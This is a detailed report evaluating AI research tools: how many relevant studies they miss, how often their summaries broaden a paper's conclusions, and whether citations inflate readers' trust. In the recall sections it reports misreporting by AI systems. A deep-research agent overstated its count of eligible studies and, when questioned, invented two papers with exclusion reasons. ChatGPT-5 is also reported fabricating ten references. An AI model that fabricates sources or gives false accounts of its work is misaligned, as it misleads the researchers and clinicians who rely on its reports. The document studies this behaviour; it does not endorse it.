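Checking statements against the web also produces errors. Four experts labelled 80 statements, and the checking agent agreed with them on 73% when wrong and unknown counted as one category. Wang and colleagues had an expert re-examine 20 of the disagreements with help from GPT-5.2, and the expert sided with the agent in 70% of them. That suggests the agent is more accurate than the 73% implies, but GPT-5.2 is from the same family as the model being examined. The agent can also confirm a mistake that many web pages repeat, such as the description of the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer.

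## How much relevant research do the tools miss?

Testers check for missing studies by comparing the tools' results with the lists of included studies in systematic reviews, because readers can't tell from a report alone what it left out. They often choose reviews from Cochrane, an international network, because its authors also publish their search strategies, so anyone can repeat the search.

### Screening recall and search recall

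Recall can be measured for screening alone or for a whole search. In screening, a tool decides which papers to keep from a list that a search has already found. In a whole search, it also has to find the papers. Suppose the education adviser's tool finds nine of the twelve watermark studies, and its screening step keeps eight of those nine. Its screening recall is 8/9, or 89%, but its recall for the whole search is 8/12, or 67%. A company could truthfully advertise 89% recall even though the tool missed a third of the studies.

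The best-known screening result comes from otto-SR, developed by Christian Cao's team at the University of Toronto. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint first posted in June 2025, describes a test on 32,357 citations from five published reviews. Using GPT-4.1, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the studies that the reviews had included, while pairs of graduate-level researchers kept 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant papers. According to otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the user uploads the list of citations, so these figures cover only screening, not the search that produced the list.

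The team then redid all 12 reviews in an issue of Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 citations in total. In a May 2026 conference abstract, Cao writes that this took two days and replaced about 12 work-years. *Why can’t epidemiology be automated (yet)?* notes that this comparison assumes one year of work per review. People also checked every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original reviews, and the two days may not include their time.

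otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. The new analyses made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in a third. Because otto-SR was also updating the reviews, some of the extra studies may have appeared after the originals.

### Doubts about otto-SR

The study has so far appeared only as a preprint and in conference abstracts, so it lacks full peer review. The first version claimed "superhuman performance". The abstract of the revised preprint drops the phrase, but the conference abstract keeps it. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, notes that the developers had not released the tool to the public as of 2026, and the page's compiler could not assess it.

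The human score of 81.7% also looks low for people working in pairs. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, a randomised trial in which 280 people made 24,942 screening decisions, one person working alone caught about 87% of relevant studies. Elicit puts the figure at 98% for two human reviewers screening abstracts. By that standard, otto-SR is about as good as a pair of people, not far better.

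The two human figures differ partly because some reviewers were stricter than others. The pairs in Elicit's comparison rejected 69% of the irrelevant abstracts, while the pairs in the otto-SR study rejected 98% of the irrelevant papers. Reviewers who keep anything doubtful miss fewer studies but have more to read at the next stage. otto-SR did much better than equally strict reviewers, which could save a great deal of work, but a team that cares most about completeness can choose to be less strict.

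The reference lists may also be incomplete. The five-review test counted the original authors' decisions as correct, but the Cochrane exercise suggests that such reviews miss eligible studies.

Results also vary by model. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three older models on five reviews. In title and abstract screening, recall was 90% to 100% for Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash but 77% to 89% for Qwen 2.5.

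### Relevant studies near the bottom of the list

Some reviewers use a model to rank abstracts, hoping to read only the top of the list. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, tested whether this is safe. They repeated the searches behind 25 recent Cochrane reviews and had GPT-5 rank the resulting 144,120 abstracts by how likely each was to belong in the review. They gave the model each review's criteria and one example of an included study.

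GPT-5 ranked 425 of the 535 main publications in the top 15% and the other 110 lower. A reviewer working down the ranking would have had to read 89% of the abstracts to find all 535, and 96% to also find every secondary publication, such as protocols and subgroup analyses.

ASReview, a screening program that learns from the reviewer's decisions, had a similar problem. For each of ten of the reviews, Sung and colleagues read up to 500 abstracts in the order the program suggested. They found 89% of the included publications but missed 46. The program might have found these soon afterwards, since it continues to learn, but a reviewer who stopped at 500 wouldn't know they existed. The researchers could not explain why GPT-5 ranked some included studies so low, and acknowledged that a better prompt might have helped.

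Selection is harder when some studies look relevant but don't meet a review's criteria. *The 52.7% Problem* (2026), a blog post, describes MetaSyn, a benchmark based on 442 reviews from the Nature family of journals. Its pool of about 140,000 articles deliberately includes such studies. Retrieval found up to 90.9% of the correct studies, but the AI agents were still unreliable at choosing them.

### Eleven of 23 dental studies

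Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues (2025) tested searching and screening together in *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*. In May 2025, they asked ChatGPT's deep-research agent, which they describe as version 4.1, to search PubMed for studies of AI in dental implantology published from 2020 to 2025. They gave it search terms and rules for inclusion.

Two researchers did the same search by hand. They found 124 records, rejected 83 after reading the titles and abstracts, read the other 41 in full, and kept 23. The agent reported finding 114 records but listed only 11 studies, all of them among the researchers' 23. Its recall was therefore 11/23, or 47.8%. It took 19 minutes, while the two researchers took 13 and 15 hours.

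The agent had also reported 13 eligible studies. When the researchers asked about the missing two, it made up two papers, with summaries and reasons for excluding them.

It is unclear whether the agent's search missed the 12 studies or the agent found them and rejected them during screening. If all 114 of its records were among the researchers' 124, its search missed only ten, so it must have found and rejected at least two of the 12. But the agent's figure of 114 may be no more reliable than its figure of 13.

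The result is also imprecise because it comes from one run on one topic. With only 23 studies, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 67%. The number of missed studies is also uncertain, because the topic-by-topic account lists 17, not 12. If 17 is correct, recall is 11/28, or 39%. Bencze and colleagues conclude that the agent can help someone judge whether a topic is new and worth reviewing, but can't yet carry out the review.

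### What ChatGPT and human reviewers each found

A newer model did better on a similar test in cardiology. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus, Scite and PubMed on four questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. It used the free versions of the AI tools between August 2025 and January 2026. Three specialists rated the articles without knowing which tool had found them.

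ChatGPT-5 came first, with 90% of its articles rated relevant. But this measures precision, not how much the tool missed. To compare its coverage with that of human reviewers, the researchers took four published systematic reviews with 59 studies in total and asked ChatGPT-5 for the same number of clinical studies on each topic. Only 25 studies (42%) appeared on both lists. The table shows how the specialists rated them.

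| Where the studies appeared | Studies | Rated relevant | Key references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lists | 25 | 24 | 12 |
| Human reviews only | 34 | 18 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-5 only | 34 | 12 | 7 |

The 42% figure understates how well ChatGPT-5 did. Across the three rows, the specialists rated 54 studies as relevant. The human reviews included 42 of these (78%), and ChatGPT-5 found 36 (67%). Both the human reviews and ChatGPT-5 included 19 of the 26 key references. These percentages cover only studies that the reviews or ChatGPT-5 found, so the true recall of both is probably lower.

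But ChatGPT-5 also fabricated ten of its references. Judging by the totals, these ten were among the 34 that only it listed, which would leave 24 real ones. All ten came after the eleventh reference in a list, and nine were on a new, broad topic for which the researchers had requested 22 studies. The model seems to have invented references when it ran out of real ones, so asking a chatbot for a longer list is a risky way to improve recall.

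Even combined, the five tools in the main test missed 26 of the 59 studies in the human reviews. Each search returned at most ten articles, so the misses reflect the short result lists as well as the tools.

### The 95% claim

Elicit advertises much higher recall, claiming that a single search retrieves 95% of the studies that end up in the final review. Like OpenScholar, Elicit uses semantic search, which matches by meaning. The 95% figure matches the result of a test in *EVALUATING AI-ASSISTED SYSTEMATIC LITERATURE REVIEW*, an abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues for a November 2026 conference. Four of the eight authors work at Elicit and four at the drug company Pfizer, so the abstract does not independently confirm the claim.

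Tang and colleagues used the titles of 888 Cochrane reviews as search queries and looked for the 7,532 included studies that had a DOI, the standard identifier for online publications. On average, the searches found 95.0% of a review's studies. They found all of the studies for more than half of the reviews, so the average for the rest must have been below 90%.

This test is far larger than the dental one, but the 95% figure has two caveats. The abstract gives no limit on how many results counted as retrieved. Elicit lets users gather up to 40,000 papers, and finding 95% of the relevant studies among 40,000 results is much less impressive than finding them among 200. The test also excluded studies without a DOI, which may well be the hardest to find.

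A review can still be incomplete after a good search, because each later stage can lose more studies. In the same abstract, Elicit's recall was 96.9% for screening abstracts and 99.5% for screening full papers. If the errors at each stage are independent, overall recall, including the search, is 0.950 × 0.969 × 0.995, or about 92%. That would be excellent for an afternoon's work, but the review would still miss about one study in twelve.

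Favourable results of this kind are common. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) surveyed published studies and found that few included safeguards a reader could verify.

### Studies that keyword searches miss

A conventional search finds a paper only if the searcher's words match its title, abstract or index terms. Hunter, Booth and Wood (2026), in *Searching smarter, not harder*, argue that this is a serious problem for reviews of ideas that authors describe in many ways. They were studying how patients prepare for spinal surgery, and one of their theories was that joining the waiting list makes patients feel relieved and empowered, which motivates them to prepare. A relevant study might describe patients who wanted to "take an active role" without using the word "empowerment".

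One study used Undermind, which searches by meaning, and Scite, which shows how later papers cite a given paper. It reports that the tools found relevant work that didn't contain the expected terms. However, it didn't include a conventional search for comparison, so it can't show how many of these papers a conventional search would have missed.

Their detailed example is also less favourable to the tools than their conclusion. For the theory about waiting lists, the two tools returned 30 papers, and the researchers read nine of them in full. None was a study they could use to test the theory. One was a review, and its reference list led them to six more papers, two of which they included. The AI search gave them a useful starting point, but they found the evidence by following references, which doesn't need AI.

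The cardiology test is better evidence that AI tools can add to a human search, because ChatGPT-5 found 12 relevant studies that the published reviews did not include. The reviews included 18 relevant studies that ChatGPT-5 missed, so someone who needs as many relevant studies as possible would do better to use both methods.

### Which studies go missing

Missing studies can skew a review's conclusions if those studies have something in common. Citation counts show the clearest sign of such a pattern. In the cardiology test, the median article from ChatGPT-5 had 130 citations, compared with 102 for Consensus, 97 for Elicit, 45 for Scite and 31 for PubMed. ChatGPT-5's articles also came from journals with a higher median impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. ChatGPT-5's articles were about as recent as PubMed's, so age doesn't explain why they had more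 citations.

A preference for well-known papers can be reasonable in a short list. Di Febo and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for only ten references at a time, and a specialist would also choose important ones. This preference may partly explain why its results scored so well for relevance. But a systematic review is supposed to include small trials that few people have cited, and a tool with this preference can easily leave them out.

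There is less evidence about other kinds of work:

- **Paywalled papers.** Bencze and colleagues list dependence on open-access papers as a limitation of deep research. They told the agent to include paywalled papers, but they don't report how many of the missing studies were behind a paywall. Tang and colleagues tested full-text screening only on open-access papers, so the 99.5% may not apply to the rest.
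- **New papers and grey literature.** Hunter and colleagues warn that the tools may have poor access to both, but they did not measure the gap.
- **Papers in other languages.** Sung and colleagues used only English abstracts, so their results can't show how GPT-5 ranks the rest.

Systematic reviews can have the same gaps as the tools, which makes those gaps hard to detect. For their review *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues (2026) looked for the full text of 229 papers and could not obtain 25. They excluded one study only because it was in Spanish, and they did not search preprints or other grey literature. A tool tested against this review's list of studies could score 100% while missing all the same work.

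Commercial interests could also affect what a tool finds. *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, an opinion piece in Nature, points out that private companies make most of the available tools and don't disclose how they work. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a tool favours trials with good results for one manufacturer's drug. The article treats this as a risk and doesn't claim that any tool does it.

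### Cochrane's conditions

Cochrane permits its authors to use AI under conditions that it shares with three other organisations that set standards for reviews. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions. Review authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They must have a person oversee the tool's work, report any use in which it makes or suggests a judgement, and be able to show that it won't compromise the review's rigour. Given what Sung and colleagues found, an author who let GPT-5 discard every abstract outside its top 15% would struggle to meet these conditions.

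UBC Wiki notes that Cochrane already uses some automation, such as machine learning to identify randomised trials. Cochrane is now choosing tools for wider use. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* reports that Cochrane received 48 submissions and shortlisted nine tools, of which Laser AI and Nested Knowledge ranked highest. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his employers, owns a stake in Nested Knowledge.

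The next step is a trial on 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, comparing people working without AI, people working with it, and full automation. Each automated task will run ten times in one day to see whether the results change. Cochrane will drop a screening tool if its recall is below 80%, or if the entire 95% confidence interval for its recall (the range of values compatible with the data) is below 95%.

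The second rule is strict only when the test includes enough relevant studies. A tool that found 180 of 200 would fail, because its true recall is plausibly no higher than about 94%. A tool that found 18 of 20 would also have 90% recall but would pass, because so small a sample can't rule out a true recall of 95%.

Gartlehner lists three tasks for the trial: abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. Searching is not included, so a tool could meet every threshold and still miss studies that were never on the list it screened.

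## How accurate are AI-written explanations of research papers?

An explainer, such as NotebookLM or the AI summary a publisher places beside a paper, usually describes only one document. Models copy names and numbers from a single paper fairly reliably, and the better research agents make few mistakes in doing so. The more common fault is overstatement, where each detail can be traced to the paper but the conclusion is broader than the paper's.

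### One trial becomes a general truth

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. The trial paper concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug were "superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" over 26 weeks, but had no effect on body mass index. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarized this as a claim that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in young people with the disease.

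The summary changes the original sentence from the past tense to the present, so a result about the trial's participants becomes a claim about young patients in general. It omits the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week limit, so a doctor can't tell that the trial leaves open whether the benefit lasts a year or whether another drug works better. It also omits that the drug had no effect on body mass index, and adds the word "safe", a claim the authors' conclusion doesn't make. The summary may still be true, but this trial alone doesn't establish it. It might well pass a citation check, because the trial is real and broadly favourable to the drug.

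Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes of this kind. The first is a switch to a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second is a switch from past to present tense. The third turns a finding into advice. For example, a paper supported the use of the Mediterranean diet in heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors should consider it as a preferred diet.

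### How often summaries broaden the claim

The study, published in Royal Society Open Science, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Two experts classed each conclusion as broad or restricted. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, reclassified 100 of them and mostly agreed. The table covers 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, and 20 of the abstracts already had a broad conclusion. It gives the percentage of summaries with a broad conclusion after a simple request and after one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

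| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to be worse. That holds for Llama, Claude, and OpenAI's models up to ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both 4o and GPT-4 Turbo. They recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still drew broad conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did.

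Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model that received the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and roughly doubled the odds of one across the models. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. They also tried only one wording. A more specific instruction, such as to keep the past tense and name the sample, might work better. They suggest that developers build in a past-tense rule, but did not test one.

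Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. Most people can't use this remedy because chat interfaces often don't offer the setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 40% of the human summaries had broad conclusions, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 76% of the AI summaries did, which is not quite twice as many. The models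 might have compared better with university press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate than specialists writing for other specialists.

### Is a broader claim a mistake?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what a summary is for. A patient who asks about a trial usually wants to know what it means for patients now, and a summary written only in the past tense doesn't answer that. Peters and Chin-Yee partly agree. They used the original text as the standard and did not judge whether the summaries' broader claims were justified.

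Some of the study's examples are nearly harmless. One abstract stated that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would act differently on the second version. The dulaglutide summary is much worse, because it leaves out facts that a doctor would need. The study counts both as overgeneralisations, so its percentages show how often the models drop the limits on a finding, not how often their summaries mislead. A reader who has only the summary can't tell a harmless case from a serious one.

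A summary can also match a paper's abstract and still overstate the findings, if the abstract states them more strongly than the discussion does. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used an open OpenAI model to rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion, where authors usually address limitations. These ratings need a human check because they came from a language model.

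Many digests work from abstracts alone. *Trial Files* describes a digest of clinical trials for doctors. The digest's software sent each abstract to an OpenAI model with a fixed prompt, and it has used three different models since June 2023. The models in the table differ so much that switching models could change a digest's accuracy without changing how it looks.

### What newer models still get wrong

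Nobody seems to have directly repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's study on 2026 models, but related tests suggest that the tendency persists. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of the evidence. For example, when asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade in place improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy, GPT-5 acknowledged that no randomised trials existed, yet answered "yes" instead of "no evidence".

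*Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated generic scientific conclusions, such as "the drug is effective," more highly than either laypeople or scientists did. Models may write such sentences because they rate them as credible. The higher ratings may sometimes be right, though, because DeepSeek-V3.1 often supported them with established findings from other work.

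Al Kalbani and colleagues, who research storms, tested how accurately Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) copied from articles, separately from how well they interpreted them. Before writing its synthesis, each tool filled in a database with one row for each of the 102 articles, including a supporting quotation. The researchers checked every quotation with a script. All 100 from Codex and all 101 from Claude Code appeared word for word in the right article. NotebookLM altered seven of its 101 quotations and gave the wrong page for 52 of the 94 it copied correctly.

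The same tools were much less reliable at describing what the articles contained. One column recorded whether an article described a prefrontal trough, a line of low pressure ahead of a cold front. The human reviewers found troughs in seven articles. NotebookLM found six of those seven but also reported troughs in 33 other articles. Claude Code found four of the seven and reported troughs in ten others, while Codex found one and reported no others. The human reviewers may have missed some, but the tools reported troughs in 39, 14 and 1 of the same articles, so at least two of the tools must be badly wrong. A correct quotation in a row is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the row is right.

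*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) found a similar pattern in AI-written summaries of clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were told to use only the trial record. On a scale where 3 means fully faithful and 1 means a clear violation, their summaries averaged 2.73 for statistics, 2.29 for factual accuracy and 1.55 for avoiding claims that the record didn't support. These scores are rough because, although the study generated 1,800 summaries, they come from one person who rated 51 pairs of records and summaries.

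Outright fabrication can be much rarer. Williams cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from medical summaries and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a ten-sentence summary would have about a one-in-seven chance of containing at least one hallucination. The clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's care.

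*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports the most favourable recent result. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 each wrote summaries, of up to 300 words, of a set of recommendations on recovery from knee cartilage injuries. A lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the summaries were equally good. The document was also easy to summarise without overgeneralising, because its authors had already agreed on general recommendations and there was no narrow result to broaden.

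### A year of news briefs at Science

SciPak, the press team at the journal Science, tested ChatGPT on a harder task, explaining new papers to journalists. Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, told the writing podcast Grammar Girl that the team usually sends reporters about five briefs a week, each 250 to 350 words long. The test ran for a year from December 2023, and the results were published in September 2025. In *Can ChatGPT help science writers*, Eisenstadt (2025) concludes that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards".

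Science journalists rated ChatGPT's summaries of scientific papers from 1 to 5 on two questions, according to *Science journalists find ChatGPT is bad at summarizing scientific papers*, a report by Ars Technica. Only one summary earned a 5 on either question, while the journalists gave 30 ratings of 1. They complained that ChatGPT confused correlation with causation and left out context, such as the fact that soft actuators (flexible parts that move a robot) tend to be very slow. It also overused words like "groundbreaking", but stopped when the prompt told it to. It was usually good at restating a straightforward paper but poor at explaining the methods, limitations or wider importance.

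These ratings measure fit with the house style as well as accuracy, so a correct brief could still score badly. The white paper limits its findings to that style and to ChatGPT Plus. A blog post on the test quotes another caveat, that the assessment couldn't account for human bias. The writers knew the work they were judging could one day replace their own. Their specific complaints are harder to dismiss than their scores, because anyone can check a claim of causation against the paper. But the test used ChatGPT in 2024, so it can't show how a current model would do.

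### What plain language adds

A plain-language version has to contain things that the paper doesn't. If a paper mentions "glycaemic control" without explaining it, a useful explainer supplies a definition from the model's training. Such additions make accuracy harder to check, because they can't be confirmed by comparing the explanation with the paper. *FactPICO* (2024) examined plain-language summaries of medical studies and found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 added much more false information than Alpaca, an earlier and weaker model. Alpaca may have stayed closer to the original wording, which would make its summaries safer but less helpful to lay readers.

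*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2's plain summaries of medical reviews, scoring claims that restated the abstract separately from explanations the model added. The abstract supported 97.6% of the restated claims, but only 64% of the added explanations matched evidence from PubMed. Summaries tailored to a particular reader did worse on both measures, scoring 95.2% and 51% when the prompt included a structured profile of the reader. The judge, also GPT-5.2, had only five PubMed snippets to check against, so many of the unconfirmed explanations may be correct.

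The same study has some of the best evidence that AI explanations help people. Fifty Americans without medical training each read three expert-written summaries of Cochrane reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote each person a personal summary. Their comprehension scores averaged 9.03 for the expert summaries and 9.83 for the personal ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the AI and 13 did worse, most of them by a single point. In some of the five cases with larger drops, the conversation had drifted into speculation or away from the main findings.

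The AI summaries may not have caused the gain. Everyone read the expert versions first, so practice could have helped them with the AI versions, although Chan and colleagues found no steady improvement within either half. People also spent time asking the AI questions before they read its version, and they couldn't question the experts. Of the 83 people who began the study, 33 left before the end, so the rest may have been unusually keen. The result is better evidence for talking to a model about a paper than for a summary that a publisher generates once for everyone.

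Earlier studies of ordinary AI summaries disagree. Chan and colleagues cite a trial in which ChatGPT-4o's plain summaries of Cochrane reviews were at least as readable and informative as those written by human researchers. They also cite a large test by Guo and colleagues (2025) in which people understood human-written summaries better, even though they rated the two kinds about equally. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that AI summaries of a line or so varied widely in length and could be less readable than the abstracts they replaced.

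### Audio overviews

Researchers have tested written summaries far more than spoken ones, and there is no reliable measured error rate for NotebookLM's podcast-style conversations. The closest evidence is the text-based test on the 102 storm articles, in which NotebookLM was the only one of the three tools to misquote them. Audio is a different kind of output, so the same error rates may not apply.

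Audio makes errors harder to find. Al Kalbani and colleagues could check NotebookLM's quotations with a script because each one came with an article and a page number. Someone listening to two voices discuss a paper usually hears no page numbers and may not be able to tell a quotation from a paraphrase. The dulaglutide sentence would also sound natural in conversation, because people rarely give the dose and trial length every time they mention a drug.

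### Summaries that publishers add

When a publisher adds AI summaries, readers may see them first without having asked for them. Wikipedia, whose articles often explain research to the public, faced this problem in June 2025. Its host, the Wikimedia Foundation, planned a two-week trial of short summaries at the top of some articles on mobile devices, written by Aya, an open model from the company Cohere. The foundation described the trial as opt-in, according to *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia pulls plug on AI summaries after editors revolt* (2025) reports that each summary carried a yellow "unverified" label. Editors objected anyway, and the foundation paused the trial. 404 Media quoted a comment from one editor that the summaries would do "immediate and irreversible harm". The editors were defending the site's reputation, and their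 protest came too early to produce a count of errors.

In December 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of the research in computer science, began showing AI summaries by default on paper pages in its Digital Library. Readers had to select a tab to see the original abstract. Nelson (2026), a member of the library's board, describes the response in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* and writes that the board had not known of the change. Casey Fiesler, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, posted an example from her own paper, and other authors joined her complaint. The ACM soon restored the abstracts as the default and kept the AI summaries in a separate tab, clearly labeled and with the date of generation.

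Readers can see from the label and date what they are looking at, but these don't correct errors in the summaries. Some authors complained of subtle inaccuracies, though nobody seems to have published a systematic count. Nelson suggests letting authors edit the summaries of their own papers, as on a wiki, but he notes that the library goes back to 1954 and many of its authors can't be reached.

The storm study documents a small case of the kind of correction he has in mind. NotebookLM's synthesis quoted a 2005 article by David Schultz but gave the wrong page. Just outside the quotation marks, it also changed his word "mechanism" to "mechanics", which made the sentence meaningless. Schultz, one of the graders, caught it. He also found that another quotation, which NotebookLM attributed to the published article, came from a referee's comment on a manuscript. A reader who knew the field less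 well would probably have accepted both.

bioRxiv, the biology preprint server, has taken a more cautious approach since late 2023. It offers AI summaries of some papers on request, at several reading levels. Nelson tried two of them on a paper about proteins. The general version had 88 words and the expert version 107, against 219 in the abstract, and he found both easier to follow than the abstract. He couldn't judge whether they were accurate, because he hadn't studied biology since high school.

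## Do readers understand as much as they think they do?

Nelson found the bioRxiv summaries easy to follow but knew that he couldn't judge them. Another reader might mistake that ease for understanding. The argument that AI tools create a false sense of being current depends on this mistake being common. Even if every summary were accurate, readers could still misjudge how much they had learned.

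The argument that AI summaries make readers overconfident has four steps: readers rely on the summary without opening the sources, fluent text with citations makes them more confident, their confidence rises more than their knowledge, and they then act on that confidence, for example by ending a search too early or advising someone else. There is good evidence that people rarely open the sources in everyday searches, and some evidence that citations raise trust. The claim that confidence rises more than knowledge matters most, but few researchers have measured both after people used an AI summary.

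### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett (2024) make a version of this argument about scientists in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They describe three kinds of "illusion of understanding", by which they mean a mistaken belief about one's own understanding.

People have an illusion of explanatory depth when they believe they understand something more deeply than they do. For example, a scientist might build an AI model that predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy and conclude that they understand the phenomenon. Scientists have an illusion of exploratory breadth when they believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only the ones that AI tools can test. They have an illusion of objectivity when they believe that a tool has no point of view, or represents all points of view, although it reflects its training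 data and its developers.

Readers of AI summaries are most exposed to the illusion of depth. Assuming that a report covers a whole field is similar to the illusion of breadth, though Messeri and Crockett use that term for hypotheses, not literature. The illusion of objectivity could also matter. In the cardiology test, ChatGPT-5 listed much-cited papers, and a reader who thought the software was unbiased wouldn't look for less-cited ones.

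Messeri and Crockett trace these illusions to people's reliance on what others in their community know. This reliance is useful because nobody can learn everything, but it fails when people lose track of who knows what and mistake other people's knowledge, or a machine's, for their own. Messeri and Crockett argue that more accurate models would not solve this, because the error is in readers' view of their own knowledge.

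Their article offers a framework and presents no new data. Some of the studies it cites don't involve AI, so they show that people are prone to such illusions but not that AI summaries make the illusions worse.

### Who opens the sources?

People rarely click on the sources cited in AI summaries during everyday searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. About 18% of the participants' Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary that usually appears at the top of the results. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one.

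The 1% may be slightly low, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each Overview. They also collected the results pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March. The gap between 8% and 15% could partly reflect the kinds of question that produce an Overview, although it remained after the researchers accounted for query wording and each person's habits. An experiment described in ProMarket is better evidence of cause and effect because it compared treatment and control groups. The effect on clicks to outside sites seemed to come from pages where the Overview was at the top.

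UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside site. However, that figure covers all searches, and many everyday ones, such as looking up a film's starting time, need no further reading.

Researchers may behave differently. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed 258,935 queries to Ai2's research assistant, Asta, from people who had agreed to share their data. In Asta's report tool, clicking on a citation opens a card with excerpts from the paper and a link to it. Users clicked on this evidence 27% more often in their fourth query than in their first. That could be a rise from 10% to about 13%, or from 50% to about 64%, so the figure doesn't show whether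 checking was common. It also includes clicks by people who read the excerpt but never opened the paper.

In Asta's search tool, which returns a list of papers with short summaries, clicks on the papers fell by 24% over the same period. Haddad and colleagues suggest that the list gave experienced users enough context. The median session with the report tool lasted eight minutes, including about two minutes to produce the report, which left little time to read the papers it drew on.

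Some users may have read the papers later. About half of those who used the report tool went back to an earlier report, typically within a few hours. A report is unlikely to go out of date that quickly, but Haddad and colleagues note that saved reports may need updating as new papers appear. Someone who rereads a report after six months could believe they are well informed even though the field has changed.

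### Do citations raise trust?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affect people's trust in AI answers. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a website that used GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were up to three sentences long, and the researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations with them. Some of those who saw citations got links to pages related to the answer, and others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

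People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the detailed results are less clear. People trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones, and when they checked the random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that chance could explain).

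The relevant links are more like the citations in AI reports. The researchers searched Google for pages related to an answer GPT-4 had already written and attached the top results. They did not describe checking whether the pages supported the answer. Onweller and colleagues found that many citations in AI reports are on topic but don't support the claim. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that such links can still make people trust an answer more.

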